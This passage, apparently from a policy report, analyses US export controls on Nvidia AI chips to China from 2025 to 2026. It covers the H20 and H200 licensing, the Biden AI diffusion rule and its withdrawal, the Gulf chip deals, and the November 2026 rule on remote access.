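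Chinese companies used the delay to buy $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Feng and Allyn cite. BIS knew this could happen. It had defended the abrupt start of the 2022 rules by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Reports like the one in January give buyers some of that notice. Customers had other reasons to expect a ban, but the story may have encouraged them to order early.

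Leonard moved to Germany that same month, and other reporters or Nvidia itself broke the later news about the company's China business. In July 2025, three months after the US government had stopped H20 sales to China, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the chip there (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August the Financial Times revealed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

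By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's August results included no H20 sales to China, and in November Nvidia put H20 sales for the following quarter at about $50 million. The company had lost most of a market worth billions of dollars per quarter, and Beijing was responsible for the second closure.

### The H200

On 21 November 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* described early talks about allowing sales of a far better chip. The sources stressed that the idea might never go beyond internal discussion. Seventeen days later, on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the proceeds. BIS posted the formal rule on 13 January 2026, and Yash Roy reported it for Bloomberg in *Nvidia H200 Chip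 China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's 2,368. In January 2025 Trump administration officials were discussing whether even the H20 was too powerful for China, and within a year Trump had approved the H200. Hawkins and Leonard could not have foreseen that, because the outcome depended on Trump, whom Huang could persuade and who had a trade truce with Xi to protect.

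Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The policy introduces a limit on memory speed, covering chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American customers' orders and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

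The policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel to America first, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The detour is probably meant to avoid the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chip companies had made a similar argument for years, that the United States gains more when Chinese customers depend on Nvidia than when they depend on Huawei.

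### Permission without sales

For that argument to work, China has to let its companies buy the chips. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

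Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing withheld permission for large imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

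This complicates the arguments of both sides in the lobbying dispute. Nvidia had warned that American limits would push China towards its own chips, yet Beijing kept promoting them after Washington eased the limits. Nvidia can answer that three years of controls had already taught China not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Supporters of the controls can't easily explain why a country desperate for computing power would leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse. Most likely, the Chinese government accepts a shortage now to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

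Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $50 million a year earlier but small compared with the company's total revenue of $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's forecast included no more of them. She did not say why they had stopped or for how long. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market.

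Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned in a scandal and returned on 23 November after Trump intervened. His return angered members of both parties, who called for tighter control of China's access to AI chips, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that Lutnick faced Senate questions about the sales in early December. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia had announced no new H200 shipments to China by then.

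## Rules for the rest of the world: the AI diffusion rule, the Gulf and overseas data centres

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's chips without importing them, either by buying them through a subsidiary in another country or by renting time on somebody else's over the internet. BIS began to deal with this in October 2023, when it extended its licence requirement for AI chips to more than 40 countries besides China, including much of the Gulf and parts of South-East Asia, and in January 2025 it tried to cover almost the whole world.

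### Three tiers

On 8 January 2025, twelve days before Joe Biden left office, Hawkins and Leonard (2025) reported in *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* that his administration was about to issue what became known as the AI diffusion rule. People familiar with the matter described three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, would keep almost unrestricted access to AI chips. About two dozen countries, including China and Russia, would get practically none for their data centres. Each of the other countries could import a total of about 50,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) from 2025 to 2027.

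Companies could get past the national limit by becoming validated end users (VEUs), which BIS approved in advance for meeting American security and human rights standards. National VEU status would give a company a higher limit of its own in one country. Universal VEU status, open only to companies from the first tier, would let them build data centres in most of the world with a single permission.

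The rule would also cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and controls on chips alone would not cover those copies. According to the story, companies could not keep the weights of powerful closed models, whose developers don't publish them, in third-tier countries, and would have to meet security standards to keep them in second-tier countries.

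The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on Monday 13 January, one working day after the earliest date the reporters had given. The reported terms were very close to those in the agency's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Gibson Dunn's analysis, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), and a White House fact sheet (2025).

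| Term | Story of 8 January | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | US and 18 allies | US and 18 allies |
| Limit per second-tier country, 2025–27 | About 50,000 GPUs | Total performance score of 790 million |
| Small orders | Not in the story | No licence up to a total score of 26.9 million per buyer per year |
| National VEU | Higher limits that grow over time | Up to 320,000 GPUs over two years |
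| Universal VEU | At most 25% of computing power outside the first tier and 7% in any one second-tier country; US companies keep at least 50% at home | The same |
| Model weights | Powerful closed models; universal VEUs exempt | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations; first-tier companies exempt if they store the weights securely |

BIS set the national limit as a total of the performance scores it already used for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 790 million equals about 50,000 H100s. Hawkins and Leonard had evidently spoken to people who had seen the text or something close to it. Their story was slightly off on only one detail, the exemption for model weights, which in the final rule depended on where a company had its headquarters rather than on VEU status. The story also left out the exemption for small orders, which let a university or start-up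 buy about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance.

For example, an American company with universal VEU status and computing power equal to 1,000,000 GPUs had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside the first tier and at most 70,000 in any one second-tier country, so it needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance. Once it reached the 25% limit, it had to add three GPUs in the first tier for every further GPU it placed outside it.

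The 70,000 chips also exceeded the 50,000 that a second-tier country such as Poland could import under ordinary licences over three years. An American cloud company could therefore have installed more chips in Poland than all the Polish companies without VEU status combined, not counting small orders.

### The arguments over the rule

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that more capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The limits for national VEUs had the same aim. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set them to trail the number of chips it expected the most advanced models to need by about 12 months, so companies in the second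 tier could run and train AI but would struggle to lead.

The rule was also meant to curb smuggling. BIS said that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. If controls cover only the countries already under suspicion, the trade can move to other countries, which a worldwide licence requirement prevents. The rule also restricted rented computing power by barring companies that used its exemptions from providing AI computing to customers from the third tier.

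The administration also thought it had leverage, since American chips were far better than Chinese ones and foreign buyers would accept conditions to get them. Hawkins and Leonard quoted a letter from the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, who called this demand "an opportunity to pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit".

Nvidia replied that the rule would threaten economic growth without reducing misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that after BIS published the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, "drafted in secret". The Semiconductor Industry Association objected mostly to the procedure, arguing that the government should not rush out so large a change during a presidential transition and without proper input from industry. Another Fortune (2025) article reported that Microsoft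 and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule, and that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States.

Other companies wanted to keep the diffusion rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing smuggling, and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, since American AI developers buy chips and gain if foreign rivals find them harder to get.

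The complaint that the rule was rushed was only partly fair. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 May both to comment and to prepare for most of the requirements. Nvidia's argument that limits would drive other countries towards China was also weak for the time being, because China was itself short of chips.

The choice of countries is harder to defend. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Mexico were in the second tier. Gibson Dunn says they were put there because Washington believed they had not yet adopted export controls like its own. That may have been true, but the limit on Switzerland probably prevented very little smuggling, and it gave a friendly government a grievance.

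### From tightening to withdrawal

At first Trump's officials seemed likely to keep the rule and make parts of it stricter. Hawkins and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the White House was discussing how to streamline and strengthen it. Some officials wanted to lower the limit for small orders, then about 1,700 GPUs, below which a seller only had to notify the government. The story doesn't give their reasons, but the limit applied to each buyer, so sixty shell companies could together have bought about 100,000 GPUs a year without a licence.

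In early May, Stephanie Lai and Hawkins, not Leonard, broke the news that the administration would drop the rule. BIS told them the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. People familiar with the matter expected direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and one of them said officials also planned limits on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia's shares rose 3.1%. Oracle also stood to gain, because its planned data centre expansion in Malaysia would have exceeded the rule's limits.

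The official announcement came on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Steptoe summarises three guidance documents that BIS published with it. One warned companies anywhere in the world that using certain Chinese AI chips might violate US export controls. Another listed signs that a customer might be diverting chips. The third said that supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It did not bar Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad for ordinary commercial work.

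BIS had announced only that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and lawyers were unsure which parts of it still applied.

### The Gulf deal

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), published on the day of the announcement, covered one of the negotiations that were to replace the tiers. The administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The article's sources stressed that the terms could still change. The New York Times had already published some of the details.

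The story put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed it. A fifth of 500,000 chips a year is 300,000 over three years, so each chip would have to count as three to five H100s to reach that total. This is plausible for Nvidia's newest products, but the story calls the H100 the company's "current best offering", which it no longer was.

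Many officials in Washington distrusted G42. It had agreed to give up its ties to Huawei to win a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but some people at the Pentagon doubted that it would separate from China completely. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails". But Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued that China was catching up fast and that the country with the most partners would win. The UAE had also promised to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether the administration would stop data centres in the UAE from training Chinese AI models.

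The two governments reached an agreement that month, but the chips were slow to follow. In October, BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). In November, Microsoft announced that it would send Nvidia's top chips there as part of a $15.2 billion investment, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

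G42 did not get permission until 19 November. According to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), the US allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each, under strict security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance was roughly a third of the annual share of 100,000 chips reported six months earlier.

The slowness came partly from dropping the diffusion rule, which would have let a company with VEU status keep building without a new licence each time. Under separate deals, BIS has to examine each large sale. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the agency could slow chip exports, according to *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

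### Chinese customers abroad

The conditions on the diffusion rule's exemptions would have discouraged foreign data centres from serving Chinese companies, which had increasingly turned to them after the controls of 2022 and 2023. The rule's critics had said little about the effect of removing this deterrent. Without it, an operator in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. The controls on shipments to China did not apply because the chips never entered the country.

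Some Chinese companies seem to have bought the chips outright. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, June 2026) described officials' worry that companies such as Alibaba could legally have bought servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, through subsidiaries outside China. The loophole appeared after the changes of May 2025. BIS tried to close it with its ownership guidance of 31 May 2026, but the chips may already have moved by then.

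The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 made a technical problem political. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company and Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it evaded US controls to supply Chinese companies with large numbers of advanced chips.

Megaspeed calls its business lawful. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that outside lawyers were investigating (*Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). Singapore's government had been investigating the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. It questioned Huang and withheld her passport, but concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed a crime.

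Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it didn't matter to him whether she was a spy. He wanted to know whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with the export restrictions. This question is more useful because a seller that doesn't ask who its customers serve can supply China even if no spy is involved. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, according to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

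### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule on remote access to AI chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This seems to reflect either lost confidence in the agency or the agency's wish to distance itself from the text. Questions were mounting at the time about how the Commerce Department had allowed the loopholes, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026).

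The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its two main controls on AI chips. The first applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo with computing power that has a total performance score of more than 12 million (about 760 H100s). Companies are classified by where their owner is headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

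The second control requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Lai and Hawkins's source had named Malaysia and Thailand a year and a half earlier. The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights.

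Both rules were meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around the controls through other countries, but the new one has no tiers and sets no limit on how many chips a country may receive. Companies in Poland and Switzerland, which the 2025 rule would have capped, need no licence under the five-country control, but a Malaysian company does. The American company with 1,000,000 GPUs could have placed only 70,000 of them in Malaysia under the 2025 rule. It can now build as much as it likes there without a licence, as long as it stays under the limit for Chinese customers. The Biden administration also wanted to keep most of the world's AI computing in allied countries, but the new rule does not have that aim.

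The new rule's effectiveness will depend on what exporters and data centre operators find out about their customers. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they can't see whether someone in Shanghai is using chips in Malaysia remotely. Under US law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious signs. A Chinese company using a convincing front might still avoid detection. Honest operators also face uncertainty, because Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.
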